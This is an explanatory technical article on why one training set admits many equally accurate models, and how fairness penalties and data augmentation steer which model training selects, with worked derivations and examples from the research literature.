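# Steering Models with Fairness Regularisation and Data Augmentation: How the Methods Work and What They Achieve

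## Why one training set yields many acceptable models

In supervised machine learning, a developer supplies examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the object shown or loan records that show who repaid. A program then adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its predictions closely match those answers. The loss is a number that measures how far the predictions are from the answers. After training, the developer usually checks the model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training.

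Many different models can pass this check about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of one crime. Two models with the same accuracy may approve different loan applicants, or only one of them may classify a blurred photograph correctly. A developer can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Developers can leave the choice to chance or try to influence it, and two methods of doing so are common. Fairness regularisation adds to the loss a term that grows with a measured difference between groups of people. Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of the data, such as noisy or cropped images.

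### The set of acceptable models

The near-best models together form the set of acceptable models, which most of the literature calls the Rashomon set. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives the usual definition. Take a class F of candidate models, a dataset D and a loss L, and let f₀ be the model in F with the lowest loss on D. For a tolerance ε above zero, the set contains every model f in F for which

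L(f, D) ≤ L(f₀, D) + ε

The developer chooses the tolerance ε. In an example from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), the measure is accuracy and the developer accepts any model within 1% of the best, so ε is 0.01. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that ε can also be a percentage of the best loss. The class F can be narrow, such as decision trees of a certain depth, or include several families of model.

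The choice of tolerance affects which models count as acceptable. Parikh cites AUC scores on a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Logistic regression reached 0.801, a neural network 0.792 and a random forest 0.757. Parikh calls these comparable, but a tolerance of 0.01 excludes the random forest. Even a strict tolerance leaves a large set on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where over 1,000 small decision trees come within 1% of the best one. These trees differ substantially in structure and in the variables they use.

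Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on the subject, widen the definition. Developers seldom choose a model on loss alone, so these authors start from a list of performance metrics, each with its own tolerance. Two models h₁ and h₂ belong to the same set if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every metric i on the list

where δᵢ is the difference between the two models on metric i. The models need not come from the same class or even from the same processed version of the data. If the models match on the whole list and still differ by more than a set threshold on some further measure, they exhibit what the authors call multiplicity.

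Because the comparison is between two models, two equally bad models would also match. To identify acceptable models, a developer has to compare each model with the best available one. What remains undetermined depends on what is listed. If a lender lists only accuracy, the approval rates of men and women are left undetermined. Adding the gap between those rates to the list leaves fewer models to choose from, but anything unlisted, such as behaviour on incomplete applications, is still undetermined.

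More data reduces only some of the ambiguity over which model to choose. Parikh attributes part of it to small or noisy samples, and this part shrinks as the sample grows. Ambiguity that comes from unrecorded variables, or from a loss with several separate minima, persists however many examples of the same type a developer collects. Parikh also describes a procedural source, in which training algorithms stop at different solutions depending on where they start.

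### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. They studied the problems that arise when those models behave differently in deployment.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20. They show two such fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure returned one or the other depending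 on its starting value of D.

In an image example, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random elements of training such as the starting parameters. Average accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so the models were interchangeable by the usual check.

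The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. One was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the figure for clean images. The standard deviation was smaller for altered contrast (0.8 points) and altered brightness (0.3 points).

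All 50 models did badly on pixelated images, but how badly depended on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues take this spread, not the general fall in accuracy, as the sign of underspecification. A model's accuracy on clean images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. The confidence intervals for those correlations all included zero, although with 50 models they are too wide to rule out a modest relationship. A much larger classifier, pre-trained on some 300 million images, was far more accurate on corrupted images (55.5% on pixelated ones), but the accuracy of its 30 versions still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

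In the medical example, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of retinal damage, in photographs of the eye. The models differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. Their AUC scores varied more on 287 cases from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 cases, and the increase in variation was larger than sampling error would easily explain (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. These results come from only ten models and one new camera, and they do not establish that any of the models was unfit for clinical use.

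A similar test on a classifier of skin conditions is more relevant to fairness, but its evidence is weaker. Ten near-identical models varied in their accuracy within single skin types, but for most types the variation was no more than sampling noise would produce. The exception was type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale of skin colour (p = 0.03). The authors tested four types and call the result exploratory. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in nine.

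Besides underspecification, models can fail in use because they rely on shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. In one skin-cancer dataset, surgeons had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged suspicious, and a model learned to rely on the ink. A model that ignored the ink would be less accurate on held-out images, because the ink reflects the surgeon's judgement. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a structural conflict between the test score and the desired behaviour. Underspecification involves no such conflict, because models with and without the shortcut score the same.

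### Intentional, conventional and arbitrary choices

The random seed is only one of the decisions that determine which acceptable model a developer gets. Developers also select features, filter data, choose an architecture and decide how to evaluate the result. Ganesh and colleagues sort these decisions by what the developer knows when making them.

Developers make an intentional choice to get a desired outcome, with an understanding of its effect, such as using regularisation to reduce bias or data augmentation to improve robustness. They make a conventional choice, such as using a popular architecture or default settings, out of habit, convenience or a lack of alternatives, without knowing its effect. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, has no predictable relation to the finished model, so developers learn its effect only by training and testing.

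Ganesh and colleagues also call a choice conventional when developers use off-the-shelf fairness and robustness techniques without understanding their implications. The same fairness penalty can therefore be an intentional or a conventional choice. It is intentional if a lender's data scientist adds it because of how it changed approval rates in comparable models, and conventional if a colleague switches it on because the software library offers it, even if the two programs are identical. Whether fairness regularisation and augmentation count as intentional thus depends partly on how well researchers have established their effects. The evidence may be thinner for work on the data, since Ganesh (2026) writes in *From Decisions to Multiplicity* that researchers know far less about the effects of data-processing decisions than about those of training decisions.

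The categories also overlap, and according to the paper, few choices, if any, fall entirely into one. Within a single project, a developer may add a penalty deliberately, copy its strength from a tutorial and leave the seed to the software.

Conventional choices also carry a risk that Ganesh and colleagues call homogenisation. If several banks adopt the same defaults, their models will tend to make the same mistakes, and every bank may wrongly reject the same applicant. Where this is the main worry and no intentional choice is possible, Ganesh and colleagues prefer an arbitrary choice to a conventional one. They would not extend this preference to settings such as law or medicine, where a person gets only one decision.

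### Steering and searching

A developer can obtain an acceptable model with some further desirable property in two broad ways. In steering, the developer changes the training itself so that a single run tends towards acceptable models with that property. In searching, the developer trains many models, measures the property in each and keeps the best. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) drew attention to the opportunities that come from having many good models, and much later work uses searching.

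When searching, the developer only needs to be able to measure the requirement, not turn it into a formula that a training algorithm can optimise. However, training neural networks takes a lot of computation, and nobody can list all the acceptable ones. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to work with a limited sample of models and select among them on secondary criteria such as fairness or robustness.

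The gain from a search depends on how much the sampled models vary. If the 50 ResNet-50 models' scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best would be a little over two standard deviations above the average, at about 25%, compared with 76% for the same models on clean images. Picking the best seed would help, but not by much. D'Amour and colleagues suspect that also varying settings other than the seed would reveal a far larger set of acceptable models.

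Selection also carries a statistical risk, because with enough candidates, one will score well on a fairness measure by luck and may lose that advantage on new data. Ganesh and colleagues also warn that a firm could abuse selection by searching for a model that satisfies a regulator's metric without being fair in any wider sense. Steering does not remove these problems, because a developer who uses a fairness penalty normally tries several strengths and compares the results, which is still a small search over one parameter.

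### Measures of fairness

Before steering a model towards fairness, a developer has to specify which difference between groups should shrink. Three measures are common, and an invented example of a bank with 200 loan applicants shows how they can give different results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 48 | 24 |
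| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Would default and get a loan | 8 | 7 |
| All who get a loan | 56 | 31 |

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The bank fails it because its rates are 56% and 31%. It would also fail the looser "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission if that hiring rule applied to loans. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) explains that the rule requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and 31% is only about 55% of 56%.

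Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, meaning that the same share of the people who would repay gets a loan in each group. The bank meets this requirement because it lends to 48 of 60 such people in group A and 24 of 30 in group B, 80% in each case. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this measure and a stricter one, equalised odds, which also requires equal false-positive rates among those who would default. The bank fails equalised odds because it lends to 20% of the defaulters in group A and 10% in group B. It could comply by refusing four more of the defaulters in group A.

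Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their actual outcomes. A bank that foresaw every default would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, which meets equalised odds exactly but violates parity. To reach parity at group A's present approval rate of 56%, the bank would have to lend to at least 26 people in group B who will default.

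The alternatives also have a weakness, because they treat the recorded outcome as the truth. A bank, for example, does not see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues also concede that all these measures use only the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. Situations with different causes can produce the same statistics, so these measures cannot distinguish them.

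### Kinds of robustness

"Robustness" is just as ambiguous. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish two meanings for a classifier f that should assign the label y to an image x. Corruption robustness is an average-case measure, the probability that f(c(x)) = y when each corruption c, such as fog or blur, appears roughly as often as it does in the world. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure, the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is the change to the image, among all those smaller than some budget b, that harms this particular classifier most. An adversarial change may be invisible to a person and still reverse the prediction.

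*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that greater robustness to adversarial changes does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already learned to bypass, made predictions substantially steadier under small everyday changes to an image.

Robustness to distribution shift is the broadest of these terms. It covers any difference between the training data and the data in use, including differences that nobody has listed in advance, such as a new camera or a new hospital's patients. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 classifiers for one such shift on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. Average accuracy was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across seeds. Yet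 two randomly chosen models classified about half of the photographs differently, compared with about a quarter of the ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes.

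## How a fairness penalty changes what a model learns

The most direct way to shrink a chosen difference between groups is to include it in the quantity that training minimises. Most research on reducing bias uses methods that act during training. Of the 341 publications surveyed in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022), 212 changed the training procedure, 123 changed the data beforehand and 56 adjusted the trained model, with some doing more than one of these.

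With a fairness penalty, training minimises

L(f) + λ · G(f)

Here L(f) is the ordinary loss of the model f, G(f) is the fairness penalty, and λ is the penalty weight. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

### A two-group example

Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of two equal-sized groups, such as the share of applicants who will repay a loan. The most accurate predictions are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Call the model's predictions a and b, and take squared error as the loss and the squared gap as the penalty. Training then minimises

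½(a − 0.6)² + ½(b − 0.4)² + λ(a − b)²

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero:

(a − 0.6) + 2λ(a − b) = 0

(b − 0.4) − 2λ(a − b) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap:

a − b = 0.2 / (1 + 4λ)

Adding the equations gives a + b = 1, so the two predictions move towards 0.5 by equal amounts.

| λ | a | b | Gap | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
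| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0100 |

Halving the gap adds a quarter as much error as removing it, because the added error grows with the square of the distance each prediction moves. The first small movements therefore add little error, and later ones add more. The same is true of any smooth loss near its minimum, although the amounts differ.

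The example also shows how a penalty selects from the set of acceptable models. A model with gap g adds at least (0.2 − g)²/4 to the error. If the developer tolerates an added error of up to 0.0025, the smallest gap an acceptable model can have is 0.1, and training at λ = 0.25 finds the model with that gap. A larger λ would reduce the gap further but add more error than the developer tolerates.

The effect of a given λ depends on the formula it belongs to. If the penalty were λ|a − b| instead of λ(a − b)², the gap would be 0.2 − 2λ until it reached zero at λ = 0.1. A weight of 0.05 would then halve the gap, whereas the squared penalty needs a weight of 0.25. The squared penalty also cannot close the gap completely at any finite weight. A developer who copies λ from a tutorial with a different penalty, loss or dataset therefore has little idea of its effect.

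Group size also affects how far each prediction moves. If group A made up 80% of the population, group B's prediction would move four times as far as group A's, because errors in the smaller group add less to the average loss.

### Why penalties use stand-ins

Most models learn in small steps, in which the training program calculates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Approval rates and error rates don't suit this procedure because they change only when a decision changes. If a bank approves scores above 0.5, raising an applicant's score from 0.41 to 0.45 leaves the approval rate unchanged, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 adds one approval.

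*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem for the ratio of approval rates behind the four-fifths rule. The ratio changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary, so it gives the training program no direction to follow. It is also non-convex in the model's parameters, which makes the best solution hard to find efficiently. Designers of penalties therefore replace the decisions with something smooth, such as the model's scores, probabilities or losses. The methods below differ mainly in which replacement they use.

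### Penalties on group averages

Zafar and colleagues use the covariance between group membership and the distance from the decision boundary:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, and z̄ is the average of the zᵢ. The distance d(xᵢ) is positive on the approval side of the boundary and negative on the other. The covariance is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average distance. Training minimises the ordinary loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, where the developer sets c. For linear models the problem remains convex, so standard software can solve it reliably.

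The method needs group membership only during training, so the trained model does not use it to make individual decisions. This mattered to Zafar and colleagues because anti-discrimination law in many countries distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision depends on a person's sex or race, from disparate impact, in which outcomes disproportionately hurt one group. They wanted to limit disparate impact without introducing disparate treatment.

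They also reverse the problem. In the second version, training minimises the size of the covariance subject to

L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, θ* for those of the most accurate model and γ for the extra loss that the developer accepts. This is a search for the smallest covariance within the set of acceptable models. Zafar and colleagues relate it to the "business necessity" clause in disparate-impact doctrine, under which an employer may justify some disparate impact by performance needs but must keep it as small as possible. The developer can also limit the loss for particular individuals, for instance to prevent the model from rejecting people whom the unconstrained model would have approved.

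For neural networks, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, set out several penalties on group averages. One aims at equal accuracy but compares losses, because accuracy jumps as the parameters change:

L + α |L₁ − L₀|

L₁ and L₀ are the average losses in the two groups, and α is the penalty weight. Equal losses do not guarantee equal accuracy, because the loss also depends on how confident the model is. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 for everyone in group A, but in group B a probability of 0.9 for 80% of people and 0.12 for the rest. The average logarithmic loss is about 0.51 in both groups, but the model makes no errors in group A and gets 20% of group B wrong.

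A large α can also reward worse predictions. With two equal-sized groups, raising the better-served group's loss by one unit adds half a unit to L and takes α units off the penalty. If α is above 0.5, this improves the objective even if the other group doesn't benefit. Cherepanova and colleagues also test a min-max loss, which at each step reduces the loss of whichever group is worse off, so raising the other group's loss doesn't improve the objective.

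To approximate equalised odds, they take a penalty from Padala and Gujar (2020) that replaces decisions with probabilities. Its false-positive part is

| Σ pᵢ(1 − yᵢ)aᵢ / Σ aᵢ − Σ pᵢ(1 − yᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) / Σ (1 − aᵢ) |

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of a positive outcome, yᵢ is the true label and aᵢ is 1 or 0 for the two groups. The false-negative part has (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ in place of pᵢ(1 − yᵢ). Each sum is divided by the size of the whole group, whereas a false-positive rate counts only people whose true label is negative.

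For the bank in the previous section, with false-positive rates of 20% and 10%, the formula compares 8 in 100 with 7 in 100 and gives a difference of only 0.01. For false negatives it gives 0.06, although the bank refuses 20% of good borrowers in each group. The penalty would therefore act mainly on a rate that is already equal. Dividing each group's false positives by its number of defaulters, and its false negatives by its number of good borrowers, would remove this error.

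The same paper includes a demographic parity penalty, which is the smaller of the groups' average probabilities divided by the larger, with a minus sign in front. The penalty is lowest, at −1, when the averages are equal.

### Penalties on statistical dependence

Removing the sensitive attribute from the data often leaves a gap between groups in a model's predictions, because other features carry the same information. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with Adult, a census dataset for predicting high income. About 30% of the men in it and 11% of the women have high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, widened the gap to 34 points in its predictions. The gap was still 28 points when the classifier did not have sex as an input.

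Their penalty is the mutual information between the predicted outcome y and the group s, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

I = Σ P(y, s) ln [ P(y, s) / (P(y)P(s)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of outcome and group, and it is zero only if the predicted outcome is independent of the group. The program estimates the probabilities by averaging the model's predictions within each group and over everyone. In the paper's formula, η weights this penalty, and λ weights a separate term that discourages large parameters.

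For two equal-sized groups, the mutual information is about 0.020 when their average predictions are 0.6 and 0.4, and about 0.005 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. Halving the gap cuts the penalty to about a quarter, so in this range the penalty behaves much like the squared gap in the two-group example.

Because this estimate depends only on each group's average probability, it is blind to differences in how the scores spread around that average. Other penalties compare the whole distributions. MinDiff, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, uses a measure known as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The program first chooses a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two distant ones. If K_AA and K_BB are the average similarities within the two groups and K_AB is the average similarity between them, then

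MMD² = K_AA + K_BB − 2K_AB

If both groups have the same distribution of scores, a score from group A is on average as similar to group B's scores as to its own group's, so the penalty is zero. To make the groups' false-positive rates more similar, a developer can apply the penalty only to examples whose true label is negative.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, combine the same three averages differently:

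D = ln K_AA + ln K_BB − 2 ln K_AB

The logarithms make this penalty depend on the ratios between similarities. If the similarities within both groups are 0.8 and the similarity between them is 0.6, MMD² is 0.4 and D is about 0.58. Halving all three similarities halves MMD² but does not change D. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the penalty less sensitive to differences in scale. They report better demographic parity and equal opportunity on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with competitive accuracy and results that varied less with the penalty's settings.

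One of their theoretical arguments is weaker than these results. They prove that for bell-shaped distributions D is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, and describe D as the tighter measure. But the inequality means that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence guarantees a small D, not the reverse, so it can't show that penalising D controls the difference between groups better.

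Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed in 2018, measures dependence with a second model. This adversary tries to guess a person's group from the first model's output. The two models train together, the adversary to lower its own loss L_adv and the first model to lower

L(f) − λ · L_adv

The first model therefore benefits when the adversary guesses badly. If the adversary also receives the true label, the method aims at equalised odds instead of demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues also remove any part of each ordinary training step that would help the adversary. Their paper is among the most cited in the survey by Hort and colleagues.

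The adversarial penalty is closely related to the mutual-information penalty. With a logarithmic loss, the best possible adversary's loss equals a constant minus the mutual information between output and group, so subtracting that loss penalises the mutual information. A real adversary may do worse than the best possible one, so its failure to predict the group does not prove that the output is independent of the group.

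These penalties all compare groups, but counterfactual logit pairing, used mainly on text, compares the model's outputs for a sentence and for a copy that mentions a different identity.

### Constraints and reweighted training

A developer can also set a limit on the gap and minimise the loss within that limit, instead of choosing a penalty weight. In the two-group example, requiring a gap of at most 0.1 gives the same model as the squared penalty at λ = 0.25. Zafar and colleagues note that moving a constraint into the objective turns it into a penalty whose weight is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. This multiplier is the rate at which the minimum loss would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. For a penalty that is linear in the gap, the rate in the example is 0.05, the same weight that halved the gap in the absolute-value version.

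The correspondence can break down when the problem is not convex. Suppose that only three models are available:

| Model | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.10 on the gap, model 2 is the best single model. But if the objective is error plus λ times the gap, model 2 is never the best, because model 1 beats it whenever λ is below 0.4 and model 3 beats it whenever λ is above 0.2. Tossing a coin to choose between models 1 and 3 also does better than model 2, with an average error of 0.13 and an average gap of 0.10.

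Alekh Agarwal and colleagues use random mixtures of classifiers in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Their method treats training as a game between two players. One player chooses a classifier to minimise error plus the weighted violations of the fairness constraints. The other raises the weights on the constraints that the classifiers violate. The method trains a new classifier after each change of weights, and the final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each prediction.

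The first player can use ordinary training software, because changing the constraint weights amounts to changing the importance of individual examples. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, the approval rate is too high in group A, and the current weights add 0.1 to the loss for each approval in group A and subtract 0.1 for each approval in group B. The next round of training uses the following examples.

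| Past applicant | Correct answer | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | Approve | 0.9 |
| Group A, defaulted | Refuse | 1.1 |
| Group B, repaid | Approve | 1.1 |
| Group B, defaulted | Refuse | 0.9 |

A model that is given each applicant's group and accurately estimates the chance of repayment would now approve applicants whose chance is above 0.55 in group A and above 0.45 in group B. The result is the same as setting a separate threshold for each group after training. A model that isn't given the group can approximate these thresholds only as far as other features predict group membership.

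The adjustments also depend on group size. For demographic parity, they must average to zero over the training data. If group A had 80% of the examples and group B the other 20%, an extra loss of 0.1 per example in group A would be balanced by a reduction of 0.4 per example in group B.

This approach can work with many types of model, which gives it a practical advantage over a penalty written for one. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, notes that the version in Fairlearn, an open-source library, requires only that the underlying learner can fit data and make predictions. The learner does not need information about the fairness constraint or the sensitive attribute. The program also uses the classifiers' actual decisions to check whether the constraints are met, even if the learner uses a smooth stand-in for those decisions internally.

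*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* proves that the remaining gap on new data is small, up to a statistical error that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in each group. For demographic parity, this error is about ten times as large for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000. The proof assumes that the family of classifiers is not too flexible for the amount of data. Whether the effects of penalties on large neural networks carry over to new data is a separate question.

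The method also cannot handle predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group, because the model's decisions determine which applicants are compared. Its use of random choice may also be unacceptable, since two identical applicants can receive different decisions. With two groups, a developer can avoid the randomness by trying a range of weights and keeping the best single classifier. With four groups, this search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which the paper describes as requiring too much computation.

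### When the stand-in and the metric diverge

A model can perfectly satisfy a stand-in for the true difference in approval rates and still treat the groups very differently. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examined several popular stand-ins in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. Two of them, including the covariance of Zafar and colleagues, are linear, meaning they compare average scores.

Suppose a model approves people who score above zero. The scores in group A are −1, −1 and 5, and all three scores in group B are 1. Both groups average 1, so a linear stand-in measures no difference between them, but the model approves one person in group A and everyone in group B. If the developer subtracts 2 from every score, the averages remain equal. The model still approves one person in group A but now approves nobody in group B, so the advantage has moved to group A although the stand-in has not changed.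 Lohaus and colleagues prove that shifting every score by the same amount never changes a linear stand-in.

Flexible models make the problem worse. Using 1,000 people from Adult, Lohaus and colleagues trained a classifier that could learn complicated decision boundaries. When they barely restricted its complexity, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the true gap. They argue that a flexible model can equalise the averages by changing the scores of a few selected people, as with the score of 5 above, while leaving nearly all decisions unchanged.

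Using probabilities instead of unbounded scores does not fully solve this. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a 0.6 chance of repaying, while in group B it gives 60% of people a chance of 1 and the rest a chance of 0. The averages are equal, so the mutual-information penalty is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves all of group A and only 60% of group B. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, identify this conversion of probabilities into fixed decisions as one source of error in their earlier penalty. Another is that the model's probabilities may not match the real population. They report that fairness improved drastically when they modified the penalty to account for the actual decisions.

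*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) replaces each decision with the stand-in tanh(c · max(0, f(x))), where f(x) is the score and c is a small constant. This function is zero for rejected applicants and levels off at 1 for high scores, which limits how much one extreme score can offset others. It followed the true gap more closely than earlier stand-ins in a demonstration with linear classifiers on an artificial two-dimensional dataset.

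Another approach puts an upper and a lower bound on the true gap, both of which are easy to optimise. Lohaus and colleagues found that one such method, by Wu and colleagues (2019), could give a meaningless guarantee. On their artificial dataset, the method had no solution when the developer set the maximum gap in either direction at 1.13 or less. Approval rates can never differ by more than 1, so any limit the method could meet was one that every model already satisfies.

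SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, penalises a stand-in for the fairness gap during training but uses the true gap to choose the penalty's weight, λ. For a suitable stand-in, increasing λ moves the true gap continuously from favouring one group to favouring the other, so some value in between must bring it to zero. SearchFair searches for that value by measuring the true gap on the training data, halving the range of possible weights and repeating, for ten steps in the paper. The proof requires an objective with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally lack.

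In a comparison on six datasets, with each experiment repeated ten times, SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero. Only a method by Cotter and colleagues (2019), which works directly with the non-convex problem, matched it. On Adult and a Dutch census dataset, the linear stand-ins gave reasonable results with simple models but left much larger gaps with flexible ones. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they helped little with either type of model.

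Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the remaining settings for accuracy alone. When they also considered fairness, the linear stand-ins tended to improve, but it was then unclear whether the penalty or the choice of settings caused the improvement. A fairness gap of zero also does not guarantee a useful model. On the Adult dataset, every method that achieved demographic parity produced a classifier close to one that gives everyone the same answer.

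## How data augmentation changes what a model learns

Data augmentation changes the training examples, whereas a fairness penalty changes the formula that training minimises. Each time the training program uses an example, it alters the input at random, keeps the recorded answer and trains on the result. A photograph of a cat might appear shifted to the left in one pass through the data and mirrored in the next, labelled "cat" both times.

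By keeping the answer, the developer makes a claim about the task. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, write the claim as

f(gx) = f(x)

where f is the true relation between inputs and answers and g is any of the chosen changes. The claim can be false. A photograph of a bird still shows a bird after half a turn, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. A developer who rotated digits that far and kept their labels would train the model to confuse the two.

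### Noise as a penalty

The simplest augmentation adds random noise to the input, and for a linear model its effect can be worked out exactly. Suppose the model predicts w·x, the weighted sum of the input features, and the loss is squared error. To each input x the program adds a random vector ξ, whose components are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The error on the noisy copy is

(y − w·x − w·ξ)² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)²

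The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, the products of different noise components also average to zero, and each remaining component contributes wᵢ²σ². The average error is therefore

(y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Training on noisy copies is the same as training on the original data with a penalty on large weights, and the noise variance σ² takes the place of the penalty weight λ. Statisticians call this penalised method ridge regression.

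*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended the result to neural networks. If the noise is small, the penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to each input, averaged over the data. In a linear model these derivatives are the weights, so the formula reduces to the one above. In general, adding noise penalises a model whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly.

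Curvature in the network's output adds a second term to the expansion. This term has no lower bound, so minimising it directly could fail. Bishop showed that it can be dropped because it is multiplied by the difference between the model's output and the average correct answer for that input, which is close to zero at the minimum. The argument assumes plentiful data and a model flexible enough to fit those averages.

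For a classifier trained with logarithmic loss, the penalty from adding noise depends on how confident the model is. If a logistic function turns a score into a probability p, the penalty is p(1 − p) times the squared derivatives of the score. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so noise penalises sensitivity about 25 times as strongly where the model is undecided as where it is nearly certain.

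*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies a similar expansion to impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen pixels. This gives penalties on sensitivity and curvature, which the paper argues favour large-scale features over fine detail. The approximation is less reliable here because it assumes small changes, while impulse noise can turn a black pixel white.

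### Which feature receives the noise

Because noise acts as a penalty, it can determine which of several equally accurate models training produces. Suppose the target t is 1 or −1, and two features both equal t in all the training data. A linear model predicts (w₁ + w₂)t, so its squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². Every model with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero error on the training data and on held-out data from the same source.

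If the developer adds noise to feature 2 alone, training minimises

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + σ²w₂²

The minimum is at (1, 0), however small the noise, because only that model has no error and no penalty. With equal noise on both features, the penalty is σ²(w₁² + w₂²), and the minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + σ²), a little under ½.

Now suppose that feature 2 is a shortcut and reverses its sign in use. The models predict (w₁ − w₂)t, with very different results.

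| Noise in training | Weights selected | Prediction in use when t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any with w₁ + w₂ = 1 | w₁ − w₂, which could be anything |
| Feature 2 only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both, σ² = 0.1 | (0.476, 0.476) | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | (0, 1) | −1 |

A model trained with noise on feature 2 stays right, while one trained with noise on feature 1 is always wrong. The two features are identical in the training data, so no analysis of that data could reveal which one would reverse. The developer had to learn from another source, such as knowledge of how people collected the data, which feature was the shortcut.

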